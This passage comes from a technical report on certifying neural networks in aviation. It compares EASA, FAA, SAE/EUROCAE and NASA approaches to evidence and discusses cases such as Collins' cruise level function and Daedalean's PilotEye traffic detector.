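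The team does not report how often both networks are wrong together. If each made an error on 1 image in 100 and the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 image in 10,000. If a tenth of the first network's errors coincided with errors by the second, both would be wrong on 1 in 1,000. Using different simulators and programmers makes shared errors less likely, but both networks learned from simulated signs, and both simulators may fail to reproduce conditions such as a dirty lens.

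The compliance table covers the 23 objectives that level C adds to the earlier analysis.

| How the team met the objective | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 14 | testing the networks against the written requirements |
| By testing the model instead of the final program | 4 | checking that the program complies with the low-level requirements |
| By relying on the two-network design | 5 | tracing the model to the requirements, statement coverage |

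In its detailed entries, the team credits the design for only four of those last five objectives. It says conventional methods would work for the fifth, which covers how parts of the program exchange data and control each other, but it leaves that analysis out of the study.

The second network does not make the first easier to trace. The team argues that the missing traceability evidence is acceptable because each network needs only level D, for which the standard does not require it. An authority would have to accept that the networks fail independently, but the system is hypothetical, so the team did not have to convince one.

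They also built a tool that links each image to the data requirements it meets, such as an airport, a type of weather or a time of day. An engineer can then see if the dataset has no images of snow. But the distance requirements list only bands from 10 to 16 metres, while the system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away. The dataset could fill every band and still not cover most of the required range. This is a validation error in the data requirements, which tracing images to those requirements cannot reveal.

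### The Collins cruise level function

Collins Aerospace brought a real function to the FAA, one that recommends the best cruise altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, say that the company deliberately chose a low-risk case. The function is level D because it only advises the pilot, who always makes the decision.

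Collins and the FAA used an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to show compliance when the existing guidance does not cover a new technology. Collins first submitted a white paper that described

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data, how engineers collected and selected it, and the training procedure, tools and settings;
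- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria of the advisory function.

The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out the means of compliance and applies to several technical standard orders, the agency's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network on the grounds that it was a small part of a larger system.

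The approval covers the method for showing compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude from the project that such algorithms "can be certified under existing processes", but they do not report that the FAA approved a product containing the network. They also give no network size, accuracy figures or number of tests, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the agreed evidence is.

The function is a good first case because a conventional algorithm for it already exists. In principle, engineers can compute the right answer for as many flight conditions as they like and measure the network's error at each one. The agreement is therefore a useful precedent for networks that replace a slow calculation, but a weaker one for networks that interpret camera images.

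### Daedalean's traffic detection

PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the US avionics manufacturer Avidyne, is a harder case because no formula gives the right answer for an image. It uses cameras to detect other aircraft and warns the pilot. It is meant to find gliders, drones and other traffic that does not broadcast its position. David Hughes, in *Aerospace Testing International*, reports that it can detect a small Cessna 172 at 2 miles and a 9-kilogram drone at a few hundred yards. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 120 knots each would meet about 26 seconds after being 2 miles apart. An aircraft flying at 120 knots would reach a hovering drone 300 yards ahead in less than 5 seconds.

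Daedalean had already worked with EASA and the FAA on the research described in the section on statistics. Its second joint report with EASA contains a detailed analysis of traffic detection. Daedalean says one aim of the FAA project was to find out whether the learning-assurance process it had developed with EASA could also satisfy the FAA.

During the work with EASA, a network for detecting aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. Its training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a pylon with a similar triangular shape. Engineers found the error with explainability methods, which show what a network's answer depends on. A test set without traffic cones would not have revealed it.

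In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. EASA was to validate the result at the same time. The expected approval date then slipped. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025, but by June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) gave the end of that year for both PilotEye and a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista.

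Both versions are level C. AIN reported that the authorities had completed two of their four audits. These audits normally cover planning, development, verification and the final product in that order, so the authorities had probably not yet done their main review of the verification evidence.

According to Hughes, Avidyne had flown hundreds of hours of tests. By the rule of three from the section on statistics, 500 hours without a failure would support a claim of no more than one failure in about 170 hours. Such flights can show that the installation works and supply images for testing, but most of the evidence for level C has to come from elsewhere.

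In October 2025, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) still described PilotEye as undergoing certification by both authorities. In January 2026, the defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. In its announcement, Destinus (2026) calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but names no certificate, authority or approved product. It says civil work will continue, but most of the plans it lists are military.

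These reports do not show whether PilotEye or other networks under review gained approval later in 2026, or on what terms. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that several manufacturers had applied to EASA and that the agency expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but they do not name the products.

### Learning from networks in service

The published accounts of these projects contain no record of errors in everyday service. The civil functions are at level C or D, and their networks are frozen. The sign reader passed at level D because the standard does not require the hardest evidence to supply at that level, so the result cannot be extended to a level A flight controller. NASA's F-15 system had a far more critical function, but the network that had flown by 2002 did so on an experimental aircraft and under restrictions.

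Starting with advisory functions limits the harm from an error but also makes errors harder to notice. A pilot who follows a poor cruise level recommendation burns extra fuel and may never know that a better altitude was available. Collins could record the network's inputs in flight and later run the original algorithm on them to compare the outputs. The fleet of 100 aircraft assumed in the section on statistics would provide 300,000 hours of comparisons a year, enough to measure even rare disagreements between the two.

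After a flight, no algorithm can determine all the traffic that a detection system should have found. Engineers can check whether the cameras detected the aircraft that broadcast their positions, but pilots can already learn about those from other equipment. If neither the network nor the pilot detects a glider that broadcasts nothing, there is no record of the miss unless the two aircraft come close enough for someone to report it.

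## What regulators and the draft standard ask for

Every applicant in the previous section had to negotiate, because no authority has finished its rules for neural networks. EASA and the FAA agree that DO-178C and its companion standards leave gaps, but they would fill them differently. EASA wants to know how developers gathered the data and trained the network, as well as how the finished network performs. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee takes a similar view in its draft standard. The FAA focuses mainly on the finished model and measurements of it.

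According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA set general objectives before approving any application, while the FAA settles individual projects through issue papers, as it did with the Collins cruise level function, and expects broader standards to follow. A company that sells avionics in both Europe and the United States may therefore have to prepare two sets of evidence.

### Learning assurance

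EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned activities it adds to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a process that learns from data. The product must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs and be robust. Learning assurance applies to a machine-learning constituent, which is one or more models together with the data processing they need.

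EASA breaks this down into numbered objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main ones:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | define quality requirements for the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and check the data against them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | choose performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflects operation |
| LM-03 | identify the machines and software used for training, and qualify them if the safety argument relies on them |
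| LM-04 | give a quantified limit on how much worse the model may do on new data |
| LM-06 | show that converting the model for the aircraft computer does not degrade its behaviour |

Qualifying a tool means showing that engineers can trust its output without checking it separately. Under LM-03, an applicant who argues that the training software reliably produces good models must therefore qualify that software. Otherwise, the applicant must rely on checks of the model. EASA prefers the second approach, which brings it closer to the FAA than the general dispute suggests.

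LM-04 is the hardest objective to meet for a large network, since the MLEAP project found generalisation bounds inconclusive for deep networks. EASA expects applicants to combine theoretical analysis with extensive tests on varied and difficult data, so an application with a weak bound does not necessarily fail.

Applicants also have to show robustness to small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and to adverse or unusual conditions. The sensitivity calculations in earlier sections help with small disturbances, but they do not show how a camera-based neural network performs in fog.

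Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, so EASA instead asks the developer to document the whole path from the raw data through each training run to the delivered version. If the network later misreads a runway, engineers can look for the cause in a particular dataset or setting. This record does not explain the network's answers, so EASA also asks for enough explainability for engineers to investigate errors and for pilots to use the output properly. Where insight into the network remains incomplete, the applicant has to add other safety measures.

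An approval covers the computer on which the developer obtained the evidence. If the developer changes the computer or the development tools, an impact analysis has to establish which objectives to reassess.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side climbs back up through tests at each level. Training a network does not fit on this diagram, so EASA and the committee add a second V for the learning work, which makes a W. In the committee's version, the steps run as follows:

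1. Engineers define the constituent's requirements, operational design domain (ODD) and architecture, starting from the system's requirements.
2. They collect and prepare the data and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. They design and train the model.
4. They verify the trained model against its requirements. This completes the learning V.
5. Programmers implement the frozen model under DO-178C, or under DO-254 if it runs on dedicated electronic hardware.
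6. Engineers verify the implementation, integrate it into the system and verify the whole. This completes the implementation V.

The middle peak of the W is a frozen model that has passed its own verification. Step 4 should reveal any errors in the model, because step 6 compares the code with the model, which everyone by then assumes is right.

Bezzecchi and colleagues add that tests of individual programs cannot show whether the implementation matches the trained model, so engineers have to assess this after putting the parts together. Suppose one program prepares camera images and sends pixel values from 0 to 255, but a second program runs a network that needs values from 0 to 1. Each program could pass every test of its own requirements, and the two would still fail together.

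### EASA's concept papers and the proposed rule

EASA has published its objectives in a series of concept papers, which it is now turning into rules. The papers sort applications into AI levels by the role of the human user. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 cooperates with a person, and Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, which are based on how much harm a failure could do.

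| Date | Document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Concept Paper, first issue | AI Level 1 |
| March 2024 | Concept Paper, Issue 2 | adds AI Level 2 |
| 10 November 2025 | Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | proposed rules for AI Levels 1 and 2 |
| 3 June 2026 | Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | adds AI Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |

EASA states in the foreword to Issue 2 that the paper is not definitive guidance. Until formal rules exist, the agency can apply its objectives to a project through a certification review item, roughly the European equivalent of an issue paper in the United States.

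The notice of November 2025 is the first step towards formal rules. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which the agency drafted in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the notice covers both supervised learning, where the training examples include the right answers, and unsupervised learning, where they do not. Issue 2 had concentrated on supervised learning.

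In September 2026 the notice was still a proposal. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the public comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA's consultation on Issue 3 ran until 12 August 2026. EASA (2026) described the paper as the last one planned under its current AI roadmap and said that it opens the way to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The technical guidance is therefore well ahead of the approvals, which still concern functions that advise a pilot.

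### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

The draft standard is numbered ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE. It is meant to give both authorities one accepted method, as DO-178C does for software. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards and guidelines with the committee's list of learning-assurance objectives at the time, and found that only three covered more than half of the list.

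The committee presented its seventh draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025. The slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), set these limits for the first issue:

- The model must not adapt in service, and its developers must have trained it by supervised learning.
- The assurance level may be no higher than C, or the equivalent for air traffic systems on the ground.
- Information security and human factors are out of scope.

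Engineers first do the usual assessment of how each function can fail. If that assessment calls for assurance level A or B, they cannot use the standard.

Assurance applies to the machine-learning constituent, which The Air Current, a trade publication, places between the system and the item (an individual program or piece of hardware). The committee allows a constituent to contain several items, such as a traffic detector with its own image-processing program and processor, or to be part of a single item, such as a small network inside a larger flight management program. In both cases, engineers write requirements for the constituent as a whole and use conventional methods for the surrounding software.

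SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also treat safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at set thresholds. "Correct" has an unusual meaning here, since a model that misses one sign in ten can count as correct if its requirement allows that rate. Equating safety with performance is also too strong. A network that easily meets its average miss rate can still exceed the permitted rate for whole taxi operations 50 times over if its misses cluster in bad light (see the section on statistics). Performance and safety are equivalent only if the requirement covers whole operations.

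The standard has been delayed again. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then asked for comments from outside the committee by mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, but in late October 2026 the page of EUROCAE's AI working group (*WG-114*) still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

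The delay affects EASA most. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency worried whether the standard would be ready in time to support its rulemaking, and its first proposed rule appeared more than a year before the standard's latest target date. EASA will recognise the standard only if it covers ground-based air traffic systems as well as aircraft, deals with the whole path from data to integration, and reflects a wide range of industry practice.

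EASA's documents also now cover techniques that the draft standard does not. Its proposed rule includes unsupervised learning, and its latest concept paper includes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The committee plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. Applicants who use either technique will have EASA's objectives but no industry standard for meeting them.

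### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA released its roadmap for AI safety in August 2024. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024) summarises the roadmap's principles, which include using as much existing regulation as possible and gaining experience with low-criticality functions before moving to higher ones. The roadmap contains no detailed list of evidence, but in meetings with industry the agency has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them, and the last column of the table below adds evidence from earlier sections that could support each one.

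| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | comparison with every entry of a reference table |
| Behaviour | the output inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | formal proofs inside the ODD, input checks at its edge |
| Expected error | a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | error rates on independent test data |
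| Level of confidence | a quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | confidence limits, calibrated uncertainty estimates |
| Sensitivity | how much the output changes when the input is disturbed | Lipschitz constants, proofs of local robustness |
| Data completeness | whether the modelling data cover the valid input values | counts of data in each part of the ODD |

Precision and expected error are easy to confuse, but a network that has memorised its training examples can have excellent precision and a large expected error. Memorising is the aim when a network replaces a collision-avoidance table, so the relevant measure there is precision over the whole table. Expected error is more informative for a runway camera.

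Taken literally, the definition of behaviour classes a faulty output as intended if the input lies inside the ODD. The faulty network from the earlier sections, for example, returns 2 at (1, 0), which is inside the ODD, although its limit is 1.2. Engineers would have to catch this fault under another heading, such as precision, and could do so only if the modelling data include points near (1, 0).

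The FAA expects the applicant to write requirements based on these characteristics and then show that the deployed system meets them. Because most of these characteristics are properties of the finished model, the agency thinks the draft joint standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating what the aircraft will run.

### Whether the process matters once the model exists

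Pham (2025), in the slides *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, argues for judging the finished item. System designers set an item's requirements without regard to how a developer will build it. For example, a requirement to recommend a suitable cruise altitude is the same for a formula, a table or a neural network. Pham concludes that verification of those requirements should not depend on the developer's choice of method either. Pham is the FAA's chief scientist and technical adviser for AI, but offered the slides only as an engineering perspective.

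Pham also divides responsibility among four groups. The developers of the training software are responsible for learning assurance, and the developers of the model are responsible for its functionality and behaviour. The programmers who implement the model are responsible for the final software, and the applicant is responsible for the safety of the aircraft. Learning assurance has a much narrower meaning here than it does for EASA, which also includes the data and the model's performance, so the two authorities may seem to agree more than they do when both use the term.

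There is a strong case for Pham's view. Good training practice can still produce a network that fails in one corner of its domain, and one set of data can yield many different networks, of which only the one on the aircraft can cause an accident. But the argument, taken to its limit, would remove much of DO-178C. Authorities examine how programmers work because no feasible test of the finished program can establish a failure rate of one per billion hours. The FAA does not go that far, since its roadmap still requires applicants to show development assurance for the item, the system and the aircraft.

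EASA counters that a machine-learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The committee's members defend the draft on more practical grounds, saying that objectives for each stage of development limit the risk from a new technology and that the draft fills a gap without disturbing the existing standards.

The invented network shows how the two positions differ. Suppose the developers of the faulty version had recorded data only when the two inputs were within 0.1 of each other, a band that covers 19% of the input square. The network's highest output in that band is 1.1, so it would pass every test drawn from those recordings. But the ODD is the whole square. An engineer who analyses the weights over the square will find the violation at (1, 0) without knowing about the data, while one who has only test results will find it only by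 asking where the data came from.

For a network with a few numerical inputs, analysing the finished model can be enough, because a proof or an exhaustive comparison covers the whole input domain. The FAA's position fits such networks well, and its agreement with Collins concerns one of them. For a network that reads camera images, test data are the main evidence, and whether they represent real operation depends on how people collected and labelled them. EASA's position is stronger for these networks. The FAA in effect accepts this by including data completeness among the characteristics it lists, since nobody can determine it from the weights.

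### NASA's lists of evidence

Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA wrote *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (2024) for both the FAA and the standards committees. They sorted the evidence under six headings, drawn partly from the FAA's own policy work: the system and its operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture, and verification. Under this scheme, a test report counts as evidence only if it comes with a statement of fact that someone else can check.

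The team asks that requirements be realisable as well as consistent. A set of requirements is consistent if the system can meet them all for some input, and realisable if it can do so for every possible input. Suppose an engineer requires that the output y never exceed 1.2 and also that y be at least 1.5 whenever the input x1 is above 0.9. These requirements are consistent, because a network can meet both at x1 = 0.5, but they are not realisable, because no output satisfies both at x1 = 0.95. Training would produce some compromise between them, and the developers might blame the network rather than the requirements. Software can detect such conflicts before anyone collects data, although the check becomes hard for complicated systems.

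The team also applies a measure called FLIP, which resembles MC/DC but works on written requirements instead of code. Each condition in a requirement creates an obligation to show how that condition contributes to the outcome. For a requirement to warn of a "No Entry" sign closer than 50 metres, a dataset would need roughly three kinds of example:

- a "No Entry" sign at 30 metres, which calls for a warning;
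- a "No Entry" sign at 70 metres, which does not;
- a different sign at 30 metres, which does not.

If the third kind is missing, nothing in the data shows that the type of sign matters. The measure restores some of the diagnostic value that structural coverage loses on a neural network, because a gap again points to something the developer forgot. It works only for requirements that engineers can write in formal logic.

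To assess performance, Agogino and colleagues ask developers to take the same measurements on the trained model during development, on the frozen model, and on the program that will run on the aircraft. If error rises from one stage to the next, engineers can tell which step caused it. Agogino and colleagues also ask developers to justify each performance measure by linking it to the requirements of the whole system, though they acknowledge that the usual measures do not readily relate to safety objectives.

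The team includes adaptive stress testing under verification to look for unknown faults. A learning program varies the conditions in a simulator to find combinations that make the system fail. The search starts from the high-level requirements, so it does not depend on the developers' assumptions about where the system is weak. If it finds no failures, some may still exist.

The NASA team's review found several definitions of robustness in aviation and machine-learning documents. Some require that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, and others require that the system keep working in adverse conditions. The team combines them in one definition, under which a robust model keeps its intended behaviour when its input varies within stated bounds. It adds that a classifier should not be robust everywhere, because a small change in the input is supposed to change the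 answer at the border between two classes.

Developers often include more examples of rare classes than random sampling would supply, so that the network does not learn to ignore them. The resulting dataset is biased relative to real operation, but the team considers this bias desirable for training a classifier. Pham, however, warns in a set of slides that oversampling one part of the ODD shifts the model. Both can be right if the developer weights the error rates by how often each condition occurs, as described in the section on statistics.

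The report does not specify how much evidence is sufficient for a component of a given criticality. The team did not consider that question and left it for a later revision. An applicant can use the lists to find what is missing from a safety case, but not to judge whether it contains enough evidence.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The overarching properties are a more radical alternative, which came out of work by the FAA, NASA and industry on simpler ways to approve aircraft systems. In place of dozens of objectives, the applicant argues that the product has three properties:

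- **Intent:** the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the defined intended behaviour calls for under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the intended behaviour does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Intent corresponds to validation and correctness to verification, while innocuity replaces the search for unintended functions. Because the applicant may use any method that supports the argument, the approach suits Pham's view that verification should not depend on how developers build an item. The NASA team's test of fitness for purpose is similar, since it requires a component's contributions to be benign and correct with respect to a validated intent.

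For the invented network, an engineer would support intent by showing that 1.2 is the right limit for the equipment, and correctness by citing the proof that y never exceeds 1. Innocuity is harder to apply because nearly every weight in a network affects both wanted and unwanted outputs, so a reviewer can't single out a part and ask what harm it could do, as they could with a stray function in ordinary software. A workable reading would cover unwanted behaviour instead of unwanted parts, for example what the network does when a broken sensor sends x1 = 100. Input limits in ordinary code can then support the claim of innocuity.

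For camera networks, the difficulty shifts to defining the intent, because nobody can write a complete definition of what a runway looks like. Without one, there is no fixed reference for judging correctness or innocuity. The three properties make this gap easy to see but do not provide the missing definition.

The approach also puts more work on the authority. Auditors can check whether an applicant has met each DO-178C objective, but under the overarching properties they have to judge whether an argument is convincing, and two auditors may disagree. For AI, the approach is still at the research stage. Pham's list of the agency's research strategies includes studying an alternative framework for software assurance and analyzing data to support the verification of "OP's", which apparently means these properties.

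### Which evidence counts, and at which level

The table matches the kinds of evidence from earlier sections to the requests they answer.

| Evidence | Who asks for it | How far acceptance has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and coverage of the code | EASA, the FAA and the committee, all through DO-178C | every level for ordinary software, but uninformative about the weights |
| Quality and coverage of data | EASA (DM-07, DM-08), the committee, the FAA (data completeness) | up to level C in EASA's guidance and the draft standard; part of the Collins agreement at level D |
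| Results on independent test data | EASA (LM-02, LM-05), the committee, the FAA (expected error) | as for data |
| Generalisation bounds | EASA (LM-04) | up to level C in principle, with doubts about deep networks |
| Sensitivity analysis and formal proof | EASA (robustness), the FAA (sensitivity) | EASA is exploring formal methods as a means of compliance |
| Complete comparison with a table | EASA (LM-04), if the German Aerospace Center's argument holds | a research argument so far |
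| Comparison of the code with the trained model | EASA (LM-06), the committee | up to level C in EASA's guidance and the draft standard |
| Monitors and backups | EASA (safety risk mitigation), the FAA (research on run-time assurance) | conventional parts, assured to the level of the function they protect |

The guidance allows applicants to propose systems up to level C, but that does not mean systems at that level have been approved. The FAA has agreed on a method for a level D function, and the best-known level C product, PilotEye, was still under review in October 2025. The FAA has not announced a fixed ceiling, and plans to start at low criticality and move up as it gains experience.

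Within the permitted levels, the amount of work varies with the risk. The committee ties its objectives to the severity of a failure, and EASA's Issue 2 has a chapter on adjusting objectives. Neither authority relaxes the objectives for a network because it is a small part of a large system, so a level C network has to meet all the level C objectives.

### Why levels A and B stay excluded

EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning constituents contain no items at level A or B. It cites limited in-service experience with such systems and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. The joint committee, which includes the authorities and works by consensus, has not agreed on any guidance for these two levels.

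One reason for caution is the time needed to confirm a failure rate statistically. A fleet of 100 aircraft could confirm the permitted rate for level C in about a year but would need about a century for level B, as an earlier section showed.

For conventional software, authorities require more work to justify greater trust. DO-178C adds a few objectives at levels B and A and requires someone other than the developer to do more of the checks. Independent checking would be just as useful for a neural network, but the stricter coverage measures at those levels provide no more information about it. Nobody has yet shown what additional work in training a network would justify level A rather than level C trust in the result.

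The exclusion is hardest to defend for small networks with numerical inputs. Verification tools can answer the standard queries about the ACAS Xu networks in minutes, and a complete comparison with a table tests every input on the grid. Such evidence is arguably stronger than the tests used for much level A software. However, some verifiers have reported false results, and the value of a proof depends on the property it proves. A later issue of the standard could admit these networks first, on condition that an independent program checks each proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the authorities to revisit the limits as assurance techniques improve.

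In the meantime, designers may still be able to use a network in a critical function. EASA's limit applies to the level of the items in the constituent, and designers can sometimes assign a lower level to one part when an independent part protects against its failure. In principle, a level C network could then work inside a level A function alongside a conventional level A monitor and backup. The authority would have to accept that the two parts do not fail together, and many camera-based functions have no conventional backup.
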